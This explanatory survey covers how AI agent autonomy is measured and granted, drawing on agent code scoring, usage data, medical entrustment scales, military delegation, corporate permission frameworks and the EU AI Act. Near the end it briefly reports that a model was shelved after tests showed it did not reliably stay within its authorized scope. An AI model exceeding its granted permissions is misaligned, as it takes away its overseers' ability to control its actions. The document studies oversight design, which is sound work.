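In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to assess agents by reading their *orchestration code*, the ordinary software that passes information to and from the language model and carries out the actions it chooses. This is cheaper than running the agents and avoids the risk that an agent will do something harmful during the test.

One study scored programs built with AutoGen, a free framework for making agents, on five attributes. Two concern impact: which actions the agents can take, and whether they run in a restricted environment. The other three concern oversight: how fixed the agents' interactions are, how often they consult a person, and how well people can see what the agents are doing. Each attribute has three levels of autonomy.

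Many of the scores depend on particular settings. In AutoGen, a developer can make an agent ask for human input always (low autonomy), only when it is about to finish (middle), or never (high). Another setting determines whether the agent's code runs inside a container, a sealed-off part of the computer that stops the code from directly altering the rest.

Three researchers scored ten applications and agreed on a final result for each attribute. The table shows how many applications ended up at each level.

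| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Orchestration | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Human in the loop | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Most of the applications could run any code, and most never had to consult a person, but all of them kept some record of what they did. Cihon and colleagues also found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, so the people who write a framework may influence the autonomy of many agents that others build with it. One exception was Composio, which consistently overrode the default of running code inside a container.

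The raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.67 for orchestration but only 0.30 for actions. Cihon and colleagues attribute the low agreement on actions to developers being able to add their own tools, which can be hard to assess.

Kappa may be much lower for actions than for orchestration partly because nearly every application got the same score for actions. Raters would then often have agreed by chance, and kappa discounts such agreement. If the individual ratings followed the same pattern as the final scores, two raters would have agreed about 78% of the time on actions and 80% on orchestration. Ten applications are too few to establish whether this explains the difference.

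The human-in-the-loop scores are harder to defend. According to Cihon and colleagues, the applications Dream Team and GraphRAG both have one agent that consults a person, while the agents doing the work do not. Yet GraphRAG is in the lowest autonomy category and Dream Team is in the highest. The setting also doesn't show whether an agent asks before every mouse click or only after an hour of work, or whether the person understands what they are approving.

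Code inspection also does not assess the language model. If a developer replaced a weak model with a much better one and changed nothing else, every score would stay the same. The scores are therefore closer to a measure of how much autonomy an agent is given than of what it can do on its own. Developers can use them to learn early on that nothing in the code stops an agent from deleting files, but they have to run the agent to find out whether it ever tries to.

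### What agents do in use

The best data on observed autonomy come from Anthropic, which can see how customers use its models. Anthropic used a model to rate nearly a million actions by customers' agents for autonomy and to check for signs of supervision. It estimated that 80% of the actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had some human involvement. About 8,000 of the actions (0.8%) seemed irreversible.

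People were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that people are less involved in complex tasks because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and because experienced users, who grant more autonomy, may also give agents harder tasks.

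Agents also limit their own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About a third of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be asking at the right moments. A count of its questions leaves out the times it should have asked but didn't.

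Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fits the idea that better agents need less help, but the staff were also gaining experience.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Assigning a single autonomy level to a whole session would hide this difference between planning and execution.

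Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average. The average was about eight when users made most of the decisions about execution and about 16 when the program did most of the planning.

The user's expertise also mattered. An instruction from a novice typically led to about five actions, and one from an expert to about 12. But experts may bring different work. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the model and the month, each step up its five-point scale of expertise was associated with 9% more actions. Going from the bottom of the scale to the top would add about 41%, far less than the raw difference. Even so, an agent's observed autonomy depends partly on its user's expertise, and would be lower among beginners.

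Claude Code has no single level on Feng and colleagues' scale. A user who edits its plans and writes some of the code is a collaborator, and one who only approves actions is an approver. A user who turns on automatic approval is still not quite an observer, because they can interrupt and give new instructions.

These are one company's figures about its own products, and the company's model did most of the classifying. Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review an agent's work later, so it may overestimate some agents' independence. The first study also counted actions instead of agents, which gives extra weight to agents that take many small steps.

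### How far authors agree

By 2026 it was common to list autonomy separately from other abilities. Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026) surveyed ways of evaluating agents and grouped them under five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and *temporal coherence* (consistency over time in memory, context and intent). An agent could therefore learn quickly and pursue difficult goals but still score low on autonomy.

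Authors who treat autonomy separately can mean different things by it. Lassiter and Bent define it as the capacity to operate without external guidance, which is a kind of capability. Feng and colleagues treat it as a feature of the design, and Anthropic measures how people and agents behave in practice. An agent that could work alone for a day, but whose designers make it ask permission every minute, would have high autonomy by the first definition and low by the second.

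Research on automated science separates autonomy from intelligence less completely. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of system. A *scientific assistant* supports research under close human direction, and an *agentic scientific system* carries out multi-step research on a computer. A *self-driving laboratory* chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments in a defined field. An *AI Scientist* carries out the whole process, from forming hypotheses to revising them, "with a specified degree of autonomy".

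The last definition states autonomy separately, since two AI Scientists could do the same work with different amounts of supervision. But King's definition of an assistant includes close human direction, so even a brilliant system would count as an assistant if its owners never let it act alone. He does separate prediction from autonomy. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman at its task, but King holds that such a program has no scientific autonomy because people choose the problem, the data and the measure of success.

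A few scales still combine autonomy with other abilities in one ladder. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) has five levels, from fixed automation to full AGI, and sets numerical thresholds for autonomy, planning, tool use and self-improvement. The lowest level requires an autonomy score of at least 0.95 on scripted work. The next requires only 0.5, but on less predictable tasks and with at least three tools. A system could therefore move up a level while its autonomy score fell by almost half. Each threshold makes sense, since following a script is easier than dealing with surprises, but someone who knows only a system's level cannot tell whether it has become more independent or is attempting harder work.

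## From a score to a decision about how much autonomy to grant

A high score isn't enough to decide how much a system should be allowed to do unsupervised. Hospitals have to make the same decision about trainee doctors, who must treat patients before they are fully competent. Medical educators use a scale whose levels are amounts of supervision, so each rating is also a recommendation about how much autonomy to grant.

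### Supervision levels for trainee doctors

The scale applies to *entrustable professional activities*, an idea that the Dutch education researcher Olle ten Cate introduced in 2005. *Development of entrustable professional activities framework for clinical microbiology residency* gives his 2021 definition: a unit of professional practice that a supervisor can fully entrust to a trainee who has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. Treating patients with vertigo is one such activity, but good communication doesn't qualify because it is a quality of the doctor.

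Supervisors rate the trainee separately for each activity, usually on five levels. The table condenses the version in *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training*.

| Level | What the trainee may do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Watch, but not carry out the activity even with a supervisor present |
| 2 | Carry it out while a supervisor is directly and actively involved |
| 3 | Carry it out with a supervisor who comes quickly if asked |
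| 4 | Carry it out with supervision from a distance or afterwards |
| 5 | Supervise more junior colleagues |

Levels 1 to 4 are steps in granted autonomy, but level 5 also requires skill in teaching, which an excellent surgeon may lack. Some versions of the scale avoid this problem. *Assessment of Pediatric Residents in the United States* describes one in which level 5 only means working without supervision.

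Rating each activity separately matters because doctors don't become competent at everything at once. According to *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities*, 98% of graduating paediatric trainees reached the level for unsupervised practice in caring for newborns, but only 53% did in behavioural and mental health. Each level number also has to be read with its definition, because unsupervised practice was level 3 for improving the quality of care, level 4 for leading a team, level 5 for consultations and level 7, on an expanded scale, for newborn care.

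A low level can reflect a rule instead of a lack of ability. *Bridging the gap* concerns first-year doctors in emergency departments where the rules require supervision at all times, so even the best may not be able to reach level 4 by the end of the year. Anyone who treated the level as a measure of autonomous capability would underrate them.

### How consistently supervisors use the scale

The largest of these studies of consistency, from Taiwan, is *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 45,526 ratings of 466 trainees in ear, nose and throat surgery by 448 supervisors. Differences between trainees accounted for only 26.9% of the variation in the ratings. Another 10.8% came from some supervisors being stricter than others, and 10.4% from particular supervisors rating particular trainees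 unusually high or low. The largest share, 40.1%, was unexplained and could come from the patient, the trainee's performance that day or error.

Averaging many ratings removes much of this noise. Chen and colleagues estimated the dependability of a trainee's average rating, where 1 means that it reflects only the trainee. Dependability would be about 0.27 with a single rating, 0.65 with ten ratings spread across supervisors, activities and settings, and 0.80 with 30.

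However, these figures are for a trainee's average across all activities, while each entrustment decision is about a single activity. Chen and colleagues' 30 ratings cover six activities, or about five each. Their model also did not account for seniority. Senior trainees' higher ratings may have increased the share of variation due to the trainee, while each trainee's improvement over the years would have added to the unexplained share.

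Smaller studies attributed even less of the variation to the person rated. The share was 18% among respiratory nurses in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Entrustable Professional Activities Framework* and 5% among pathology trainees in *Teaching and assessing intra-operative consultations in competency-based medical education*. The pathology trainees averaged 4.72 out of 5, so there was little difference between them to measure on any scale.

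Trainees and supervisors often rate the same piece of work differently. In *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment*, they chose the same point on a nine-point scale 32% of the time and were within one point of each other 66% of the time. The trainees were more cautious, giving an average score of 6.1 against the supervisors' 6.8.

The wording of the scale may also affect how closely raters agree. In *Do entrustment scales make a difference in the inter-rater reliability*, Eltayar, Aref and colleagues (2022) trained staff in an Egyptian orthopaedic department to use a version that runs from "I had to do" to "I did not need to be there". Supervisors who use it report how much help they gave, so it measures observed autonomy. Inter-rater reliability, where 1 is perfect, was 0.68 to 0.81 with this version, 0.54 with written descriptions of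 performance and 0.27 with unguided judgement.

This is weak evidence that the entrustment scale caused the improvement. Eltayar and colleagues used it for different kinds of assessment from the other two methods, and with only 33 trainees. Some of their figures also conflict. They report a reliability of 0.27 for the marks based on unguided judgement, but the correlation and spread they report for those marks imply about 0.57.

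### Supervision levels for medical AI

The same levels could be used for a program that reads scans. At level 2, a radiologist would check every reading before anyone acted on it. At level 3, the program would report most scans itself and refer the doubtful ones. At level 4, a radiologist would check a sample afterwards. Level 3 is safe only if the program recognises which scans are doubtful, just as a trainee at that level has to know when to call for help.

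A hospital could gather evidence about the program much faster than about a trainee, by testing it on thousands of stored scans with known diagnoses. But the evidence could also go out of date faster, because the developer may replace the model within a month, while a trainee who has earned level 4 changes little in that time. One fault in the program can also affect patients in every hospital that uses it.

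Some people would limit an AI system's autonomy regardless of the evidence. In *An interdisciplinary conceptual study of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for helping benefit-risk assessment*, Chassang, Thomsen and colleagues (2021) consider it essential for competent health professionals to review an AI system's conclusions and confirm or reject them. Under such a rule, a program would stay at about level 2 no matter how accurate it became, much as the first-year emergency doctors stay below level 4.

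### Borrowing from psychology and military command

Chassang and colleagues also tried to describe machines in terms that psychologists use for people. They adapted three categories of human autonomy:

- *basic autonomy*, the ability to maintain or repair itself
- *functional autonomy*, the ability to do the tasks that life in a community requires, including dealing with people and other machines
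- *general autonomy*, which covers inessential activities, such as entertaining itself, that they think a machine cannot reasonably do

A machine can have some ability in one of these categories without first having it in another. A chatbot that talks well with patients has some functional autonomy but can't maintain the computers it runs on. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger has a little basic autonomy and almost no social ability.

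They also distinguish three modes. *Direct* autonomy involves no intermediary, and they thought no AI had achieved it. *Assisted* autonomy relies on a device that extends or regulates what the machine does. *Delegated* autonomy, which is close to granted autonomy, means that people have handed over the decisions in a particular case or task.

The most practical idea to borrow is a set of three levels of dependence from a French scale for people with autism: partial and intermittent, partial and continuous, and full. The difference between the first two affects how many machines one person can supervise. One assistant could look after several delivery robots that each need ten minutes' help a day. If each robot needed slight but constant attention, the assistant might manage only one or two, even if the total effort were the same.

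Chassang and colleagues' final classification matrix makes little use of these categories. Its behaviour column ranges from machines that follow fixed instructions, such as an algorithm that delivers insulin at set times, to machines that extend a person's movements, such as a surgical arm, to autonomous machines. The matrix has no rule for deciding how much freedom a machine should have, although the researchers say developers should keep a product off the market if they can't contain an important risk. They hoped to try the matrix on health technologies in later papers.

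Military officers also have long experience of deciding how much to delegate. In *Autonomy and the Future Force* (2016), Massie, a Royal Air Force pilot working at US Air Force headquarters, argued that commanders should apply the same logic to machines as to subordinates. Under *mission command*, a commander explains what a task is for and sets limits. The subordinate decides how to do it and reports back for guidance when approaching a limit.

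Massie argues that supervision should depend mainly on how new and unpredictable the situation is. An airliner's autopilot needs little supervision while cruising because people know what it will do. A machine facing an enemy who reacts to it needs much more, just as a new student pilot needs direct orders from an instructor. Dangerous tasks can still suit delegation. He suggests, for example, that an air-defence battery could fire by itself in an area where commanders have already cleared it to do so.

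Massie also writes that recent wars taught commanders to trust junior officers more in complex, changing situations, because the people on the spot know more and can seize brief opportunities. Novelty was therefore a reason to delegate to people, yet he treats it as a reason to control machines, at least for now. This makes sense if junior officers judge unfamiliar situations better than machines do, but Massie argues the point without testing it. His framework also places less emphasis on the consequences of a mistake than rules that tie human control of a weapon to its mission and location.

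Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that employees may refrain from something they are able and permitted to do because it would be unprofessional or could get them fired. Software agents face no such consequences, and a company can't assume that they will recognise an exceptional case and hold back. An agent's written permissions therefore have to rule out more than an employee's.

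### Setting permission before an agent is deployed

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, the oil company ExxonMobil, decides what its agents may do. They use two scales, condensed below.

| Level | Autonomous capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or returns a result when called | Does one limited task each time a person calls it |
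| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise | Gives advice, while people take all the actions |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that people define | Carries out a series of steps under supervision, with approval or a way to reverse or limit mistakes |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within set limits, without approval for each step |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitoring and adapting as it goes | Makes decisions under policies that people have set |

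The reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which sets the highest level of permission it can have, so an agent at C4 can have A4 at most. They then consider the possible damage, whether people could undo it, and who would be accountable. If the risk is unacceptable, they lower the level. If it is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

Zheng and colleagues apply this to two agent systems that the company uses. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. They rate it C4 because it can break the goal "find and fix" into steps and carry them out. However, they allow it only A3, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data. A3 is acceptable because people can check the results against the original data and reverse the repairs.

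The second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can query databases and calculate what size of equipment a well needs, which puts it at C3. Zheng and colleagues allow it only to advise (A2), because its conclusions are hard to check and the company can't undo a bad choice once the equipment is down the well.

Permission can rise as the company gains confidence and builds better ways to reverse mistakes, and fall if conditions get worse, even if the capability rating stays the same. The examples involve real agents, but they show only how reviewers applied the rules and not whether the rules led to better decisions. Zheng and colleagues don't report error rates or compare the same systems at other levels.

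The two scales also don't fit together well. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may deserve more freedom if its job is very narrow, but their table restricts every C1 system to A1. A simple program that shuts a valve when the pressure gets too high would therefore have to wait for a person to call it, which would defeat its purpose. The order of the lowest permissions is debatable too, since an A1 agent can carry out a small task while an A2 agent can only advise.

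Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, instead start from the freedom an organisation plans to give an agent and determine which safeguards it needs. An evaluator scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, how many people a mistake could affect, whether the mistake can be reversed, and how sensitive the data are. An agent falls in the high-risk tier if it scores 3 on any dimension or is at the observer level on Feng and colleagues' scale.

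Low-risk agents need basic measures such as documentation and logs. Medium-risk ones need stronger controls, such as closer monitoring and a way to shut them down. High-risk agents need measures such as outside validation, and may need approval from the company's board. An organisation can lower an agent's tier by removing whatever caused the high score, such as access to regulated data.

This approach prevents an average from hiding a serious risk. The decision-support agent in Liu and colleagues' example averages only 1.42, but it scores 3 for sensitive data, which puts it in the high-risk tier. They also calculate the average to separate low-risk agents from medium-risk ones, but it can't affect the result, because an agent is low-risk only if every score is 1, and a single 2 makes it medium-risk.

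Using the highest score makes the tiers crude, because an agent with a single score of 3 gets the same tier as an agent with twelve 3s. Four of Liu and colleagues' seven examples are high-risk, three are medium-risk and none is low-risk. Even a tool that only suggests code to a programmer is medium-risk, because it remembers the session and may see confidential code.

They made up the scores to illustrate typical agents rather than assessing real ones. At least one score looks wrong. Their purchasing and payment agent gets 1 for its authority to act, which they define as only being able to read or advise. An agent that makes payments should get 3, which would move it from the medium-risk tier to the high-risk one. Mistakes like this matter a lot because the tier depends heavily on single scores.

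### Changing permission while an agent works

Weber and Taneja (2026) propose in *The Digital Apprentice* that an agent earn permission one skill at a time, much as a trainee doctor does. The agent first watches a professional work, then writes drafts for the professional to review, then proposes outputs that take effect once approved, and finally works independently while software monitors it.

After the first step, an agent can be promoted only if the rate at which people correct its outputs is below a set limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier. If there is a reliable automatic quality check, enough of the outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorise the promotion. Demotion happens automatically if corrections become too frequent or the agent's inputs become too unfamiliar.

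Suppose each review period covers 50 outputs and the limit is 5%. If people correct 6, 5, 4 and 2 outputs in successive periods, the rate has fallen from 12% to 4%, and the agent qualifies. However, an agent that needed no corrections from the start would never qualify, because its rate could not fall below zero. Weber and Taneja could fix this by dropping the requirement to improve once the rate is low enough.

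A low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. Suppose an agent consistently makes errors in 10% of its outputs. If a careful reviewer catches 80% of them, the correction rate is 8%. If the reviewer gets bored and catches only 30%, the rate falls to 3% and the agent qualifies without having improved. Weber and Taneja recognise this danger and recommend seeded checks, in which supervisors plant errors to see whether the reviewer notices. The problem may be worse after the last promotion, because people then look only at exceptions and have fewer chances to correct anything.

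Weber and Taneja's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each part. One AI model wrote the answers and another scored them. The average score was 0.717 when the first model could only search the professional's documents, and 0.957 after the system had turned those documents into examples of the professional's methods and style. It dropped to 0.930 on unfamiliar topics and returned to 0.957 when the system switched technique. They reported no promotions or demotions, so the pilot tested their measure of quality but not their rules for changing an agent's permission.

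Under Shajari's proposal, an agent's permission can change even if its performance doesn't. An organisation sets a maximum, and how much the agent is permitted to do within it depends on evidence that is both *valid* (still sound) and *applicable* (relevant to current conditions). A test of a trading agent in calm markets may still be valid, but it is weak evidence of how the agent will trade in a crash.

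If a crash begins, the system could lower the agent's trading limits, require approval for each trade or allow it only to make recommendations. The agent could regain its freedom once the market calms or somebody produces good evidence about how it behaves in a crash. Some sets of permissions can't be ranked. For example, an agent that may make large trades with approval has neither clearly more nor less freedom than one that may make small trades without approval.

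Shajari also deals with actions that are already waiting when permission changes. Each version of the agent's permission has a number. If the agent places an order under version 41 and the agent's limit falls before the order goes out, the version becomes 42. Software at the point where orders leave the system then rejects the order, and the agent has to ask again.

He tested the design with a set of trading scenarios and a simulated broker. The software reduced and restored permission as the evidence changed, ignored irrelevant changes, and rejected out-of-date orders. These tests show that the program follows its rules in one setting, but not whether the rules would prevent losses in a real market. The system can also respond only to changes it detects, and somebody has to specify in advance which conditions each piece of evidence depends on. It might therefore miss a new kind of market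 failure that leaves those conditions unchanged.

### When an approval is worth its cost

Human approval takes time, so whether to require it depends on how much loss it prevents. Suppose a company's agent issues refunds and deletes old customer records. Each approval costs the company $3 in staff time and catches 80% of the agent's errors.

| | Refund | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 1% | 0.1% |
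| Loss if there is an error | $200 | $50,000 |
| Average loss per action without approval | $2 | $50 |
| Average loss that approval prevents | $1.60 | $40 |
| Cost of approval | $3 | $3 |
| Better choice | Skip approval | Require approval |

The agent makes a tenth as many errors deleting records as it does issuing refunds, yet only deletions need approval. Any single permission level for the whole agent would be too strict for one task or too loose for the other. A promotion rule with the same error limit for both tasks would also fail, because a review of 50 deletions would usually find no errors and the agent would seem ready to delete records without approval.

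Approval is worth its cost when the average loss per action exceeds $3.75, because 80% of $3.75 is $3. Dropping approval for deletions would save the company money only if the error rate fell below about 1 in 13,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was that low would take about 40,000 deletions without an error.

Making deletions reversible would probably be easier. If a backup reduced the loss from a bad deletion to $500, the average loss per deletion would be 50 cents, and approval would prevent only 40 cents. The company could then let the agent delete records by itself, even though the agent would be no more capable.

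The value of requiring approval depends on how well staff review each deletion. If they approved almost everything and caught only 5% of bad deletions, approval would prevent $2.50 of losses per deletion and cost $3. Dropping it would save 50 cents per deletion, but improving the review could save far more.

The figures that matter most are often the hardest to estimate. A company may have thousands of past refunds to learn from but no record of a disastrous deletion. Error rates can also change if people try to exploit the agent. Refunds need approval once the error rate passes about 1.9%, and a fraudster who learned to trick the agent could push the rate past that within hours. For a medical decision, the company would also have to put a price on harm to patients, which many people would refuse to do.

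An approval requirement also doesn't constrain an agent that can ignore it. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). These results are evidence that observed autonomy can exceed granted autonomy, which is a reason to enforce permissions with software the agent doesn't control.

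### Levels of autonomy in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, refers to levels of autonomy but doesn't define them or provide a way to measure them. Article 3 describes an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The introductory text explains that this means some independence from human involvement and some ability to work without human intervention.

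This vagueness does little harm in the definition, which has to cover many kinds of software. It matters more in Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems in proportion to their risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Each company has to decide its system's level of autonomy for itself. One company might use Zheng and colleagues' permissions and another Feng and colleagues' user roles, and a regulator would have no official table for converting between them.

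The Act classifies systems as high-risk mostly by their purpose, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits. A program that only ranks applicants for a human recruiter can therefore be high-risk despite having very little autonomy, and an agent that manages a warehouse's stock unaided may not be high-risk.

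## One missile, one car, one software agent and one doctor on the same scales

The scales described so far come from different fields, and each suits the work it was designed for. Placing the same four actors on several of them shows how far they agree. The four are a fire-and-forget homing missile whose target a person has chosen, a driverless taxi that works in one city, a coding agent whose user approves a plan and then lets it run, and a doctor halfway through specialist training.

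The placements in the table are illustrative. Nobody has tested these four together, and another evaluator could reasonably change most of the entries. The NIST scores run from 0 to 10. The user's role comes from Feng and colleagues' scale for software agents, the intelligence test is ARC-AGI-3, and the supervision levels are the ones hospitals use for trainees.

| Scale | Homing missile | Driverless taxi | Coding agent | Trainee doctor |
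|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST: independence | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| NIST: mission complexity | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| NIST: environmental complexity | 3 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Scharre: where the person is | Out of the loop | On the loop | On the loop | In the loop for many treatments |
| Scharre: complexity of the machine | Automated | Autonomous | Autonomous | Does not apply |
| Scharre: type of decision | How to reach the target | How to drive to the address | How to carry out the plan | What is wrong with the patient, and what to do |
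| User's role (1–5) | 5, observer | 4, approver | 4, approver | 3, consultant |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Does not apply | Does not apply | 62.7% or 99.9% with GPT-6 Astra, depending on the harness | Not measured, though people can solve the games |
| Supervision level (1–5) | 4, for its only task | 3 | 2 to 4, depending on the task | 2 to 4, depending on the activity |

Several of these entries apply a scale to a case it doesn't fit well. Of the four, only the taxi is the kind of machine the NIST group meant to cover. An observer on Feng and colleagues' ladder can switch the agent off, but nobody can switch off this missile. Scharre's second dimension concerns how predictably a machine's behaviour follows from its code, so it doesn't apply to a doctor.

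### Where the rankings agree and where they reverse

NIST's independence axis, Scharre's first dimension and the user's role all rank the missile first and the doctor last. This agreement is weak evidence that the scales are sound, because all three measure much the same thing, how little people intervene.

From most to least complex mission, the order is doctor, agent, taxi, missile, which is the reverse of the order for independence. This is partly because of how people assign work. Engineers can leave a missile alone because they have removed almost everything from its job except steering. A hospital keeps a senior doctor within reach of a trainee because the trainee's work is open-ended. But a fully trained surgeon would score high on both scales, and a remote-controlled toy car would score low on both.

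The doctor's environment scores as the most complex, followed by the taxi's, the agent's and the missile's. The missile's 3 is the most debatable score in the table. The sky contains few obstacles, which suggests a low score, but the target turns sharply and drops flares, and only a few of the missile's possible steering commands lead to a hit. By the NIST group's ratio of available choices to workable ones, the missile's environment would count as complex.

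The supervision scale does not rank the four overall, because each level applies to one activity. The doctor might be at level 4 for treating vertigo and level 2 for an operation, while the missile is at level 4 for the only thing it does. The two level 4s do not mean that an army trusts the missile as much as a hospital trusts the doctor.

The intelligence test can't rank all four either. It separates the doctor and the software agent, both able to learn an unfamiliar game, from the missile and the car, which can't attempt one. The order of the doctor and the agent is unknown until someone tests the doctor.

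### How the weights decide the order

An evaluator who wants a single ranking has to combine the axes, and the ranking depends on the weight given to each axis. The next table uses the NIST scores above.

| Weights for independence, mission and environment | Missile | Taxi | Agent | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.7 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 5.7 |

With equal weights the doctor comes first and the missile last. When independence counts for 80% of the total, they swap places.

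If independence counts for less than half of the total weight, and mission and environment share the rest equally, the doctor ranks first. With the rest still shared equally, the taxi ranks first when independence counts for between half and three-quarters, and the missile ranks first above that. The coding agent does not rank first under any set of weights.

Each of these choices is reasonable. An officer who expects the enemy to jam every radio link has good reason to care mostly about independence. A manager who needs somebody to cover a ward overnight will care more about the range of problems that person can handle. The weights depend on what the evaluator wants the actor to do, so a ranking published without them is incomplete.

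None of the four can be ranked above another on these scores without weighting the axes, because in every pair each actor beats the other on at least one axis. Actors of the same kind are the most likely to be rankable without weights, as Antsaklis's two cars are, but a common scale is least needed for comparing them.

The scores are ordinal levels, so renumbering them can change their averages, as it did with Sheridan and Verplank's levels. The weights would matter even if the scores were exact measurements. Suppose the evaluators decide that the last steps towards full independence are the hardest and renumber the top of that axis so that 9 becomes 18. The order stays the same, but the missile's equal-weight average rises from 4.7 to 7.7, above the doctor's 7.3. Both numberings are legitimate, so neither average has a fixed meaning.

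Multiplying levels, as Young's formula for aircraft does with a level and a rating, also requires that zero mean the property is absent. Suppose one machine scores 9 for independence and 2 for mission complexity, and another scores 4 for both. The products are 18 and 16, so the first machine is ahead. If the evaluators had numbered the levels from 0 instead of 1, the first machine would score 8 and 1, and the second would score 3 for both. The products would be 8 and 9, so the second machine would be ahead. Sheridan and Verplank's scale happens to start at 1, while the car industry's starts at 0.

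### The case against ordered levels

Some critics think the trouble starts earlier, with the idea of putting autonomy on a ladder. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, object to seven common beliefs:

- Autonomy is a single quantity.
- Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning future machines.
- Autonomy is a component that engineers can add.
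- "Autonomous systems" really are autonomous.
- A fully autonomous machine no longer has to work with people.
- Machines simply replace or multiply human ability.
- Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

The first belief matters most for a common scale. Like Johnson's earlier paper with some of the same co-authors, the article separates self-sufficiency (managing without help) from self-directedness (freedom from outside control) and plots one against the other. A machine with little of either is a burden to its operators. People rely too little on a machine that is self-sufficient but closely controlled, and trust a machine too much when they leave it free to act beyond its abilities. A machine with a lot of both can still cause trouble, because the people around it may not understand what it is doing or be able to predict what it will do next.

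The chart works for people too. A trainee who does excellent work under a rule that requires constant supervision is in the under-reliance corner. A coding agent that runs with automatic approval and often breaks things is in the over-trust corner. A single ladder could put both on the same middle rung, although the trainee should have more freedom and the agent less.

Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that levels aren't consistently ordinal, because it isn't always clear which of two actions is more autonomous. If that is right, even the rankings in the previous tables are doubtful. For example, the taxi asks for help when it is confused and the missile never does, so the missile is more autonomous if fewer requests mean more autonomy. But the taxi is able to recognise its own limits, an ability the missile lacks.

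The fourth belief is wrong because any claim of autonomy depends on the task and setting, as it did with the vehicles in the Urban Challenge. The same is true of people. A US Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous but depends on a team, which depends on the rest of the Navy.

The article was partly a response to the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), which advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. The Board had reviewed many of the department's studies of levels and found them unhelpful to designers. It argued that levels draw attention to the computer rather than to how the computer and its operator work together. It also argued that levels suggest a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, when it may be doing several things at once, some with a person in the loop and some without.

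According to the Board, much of this came from a misunderstanding. Sheridan had intended his levels as a vocabulary for describing what a person and a machine were doing at a given moment, but later planners treated them as milestones for building better machines.

The Defense Science Board proposed a framework in three parts to replace the levels. The first part looks at who benefits from the autonomy: the operator of one vehicle or sensor, the leader of a team, or the commander of the mission. The second follows the mission from start to finish, because a drone may take off and land by itself but need its crew when something unexpected happens in between. The third is a list of five trade-offs that designers should make deliberately:

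- the best performance in expected situations, or resilience in unexpected ones
- following a plan efficiently, or checking thoroughly that it still makes sense
- central control, or decisions spread among many units
- a close view of one place, or a wide view of the whole situation
- short-term goals, or long-term ones

The Board's example of the first trade-off is the growing use of military drones. Planners had expected to keep about 20 patrols in the air, but demand rose to 85 around the clock. This was more than the system was designed for, and a single patrol commonly came to need 170 people. A level assigned to the aircraft would not account for those people.

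The framework could improve the design of all three machines in the table. With it, the taxi service's designers would pay more attention to the staff who handle requests and to what happens when hundreds of cars need help at once. But it produces descriptions and questions, not a score, so it can't rank the taxi against the missile. The Board was advising people who design and buy machines, and they seldom need that comparison.

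*DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) presented the framework at a defence industry conference, and Husar and Stracener (2015) tried to develop it further. But *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy* (Ilachinski, 2017) still listed the lack of a universally agreed framework among four main gaps facing the Pentagon.

### Evidence from operators

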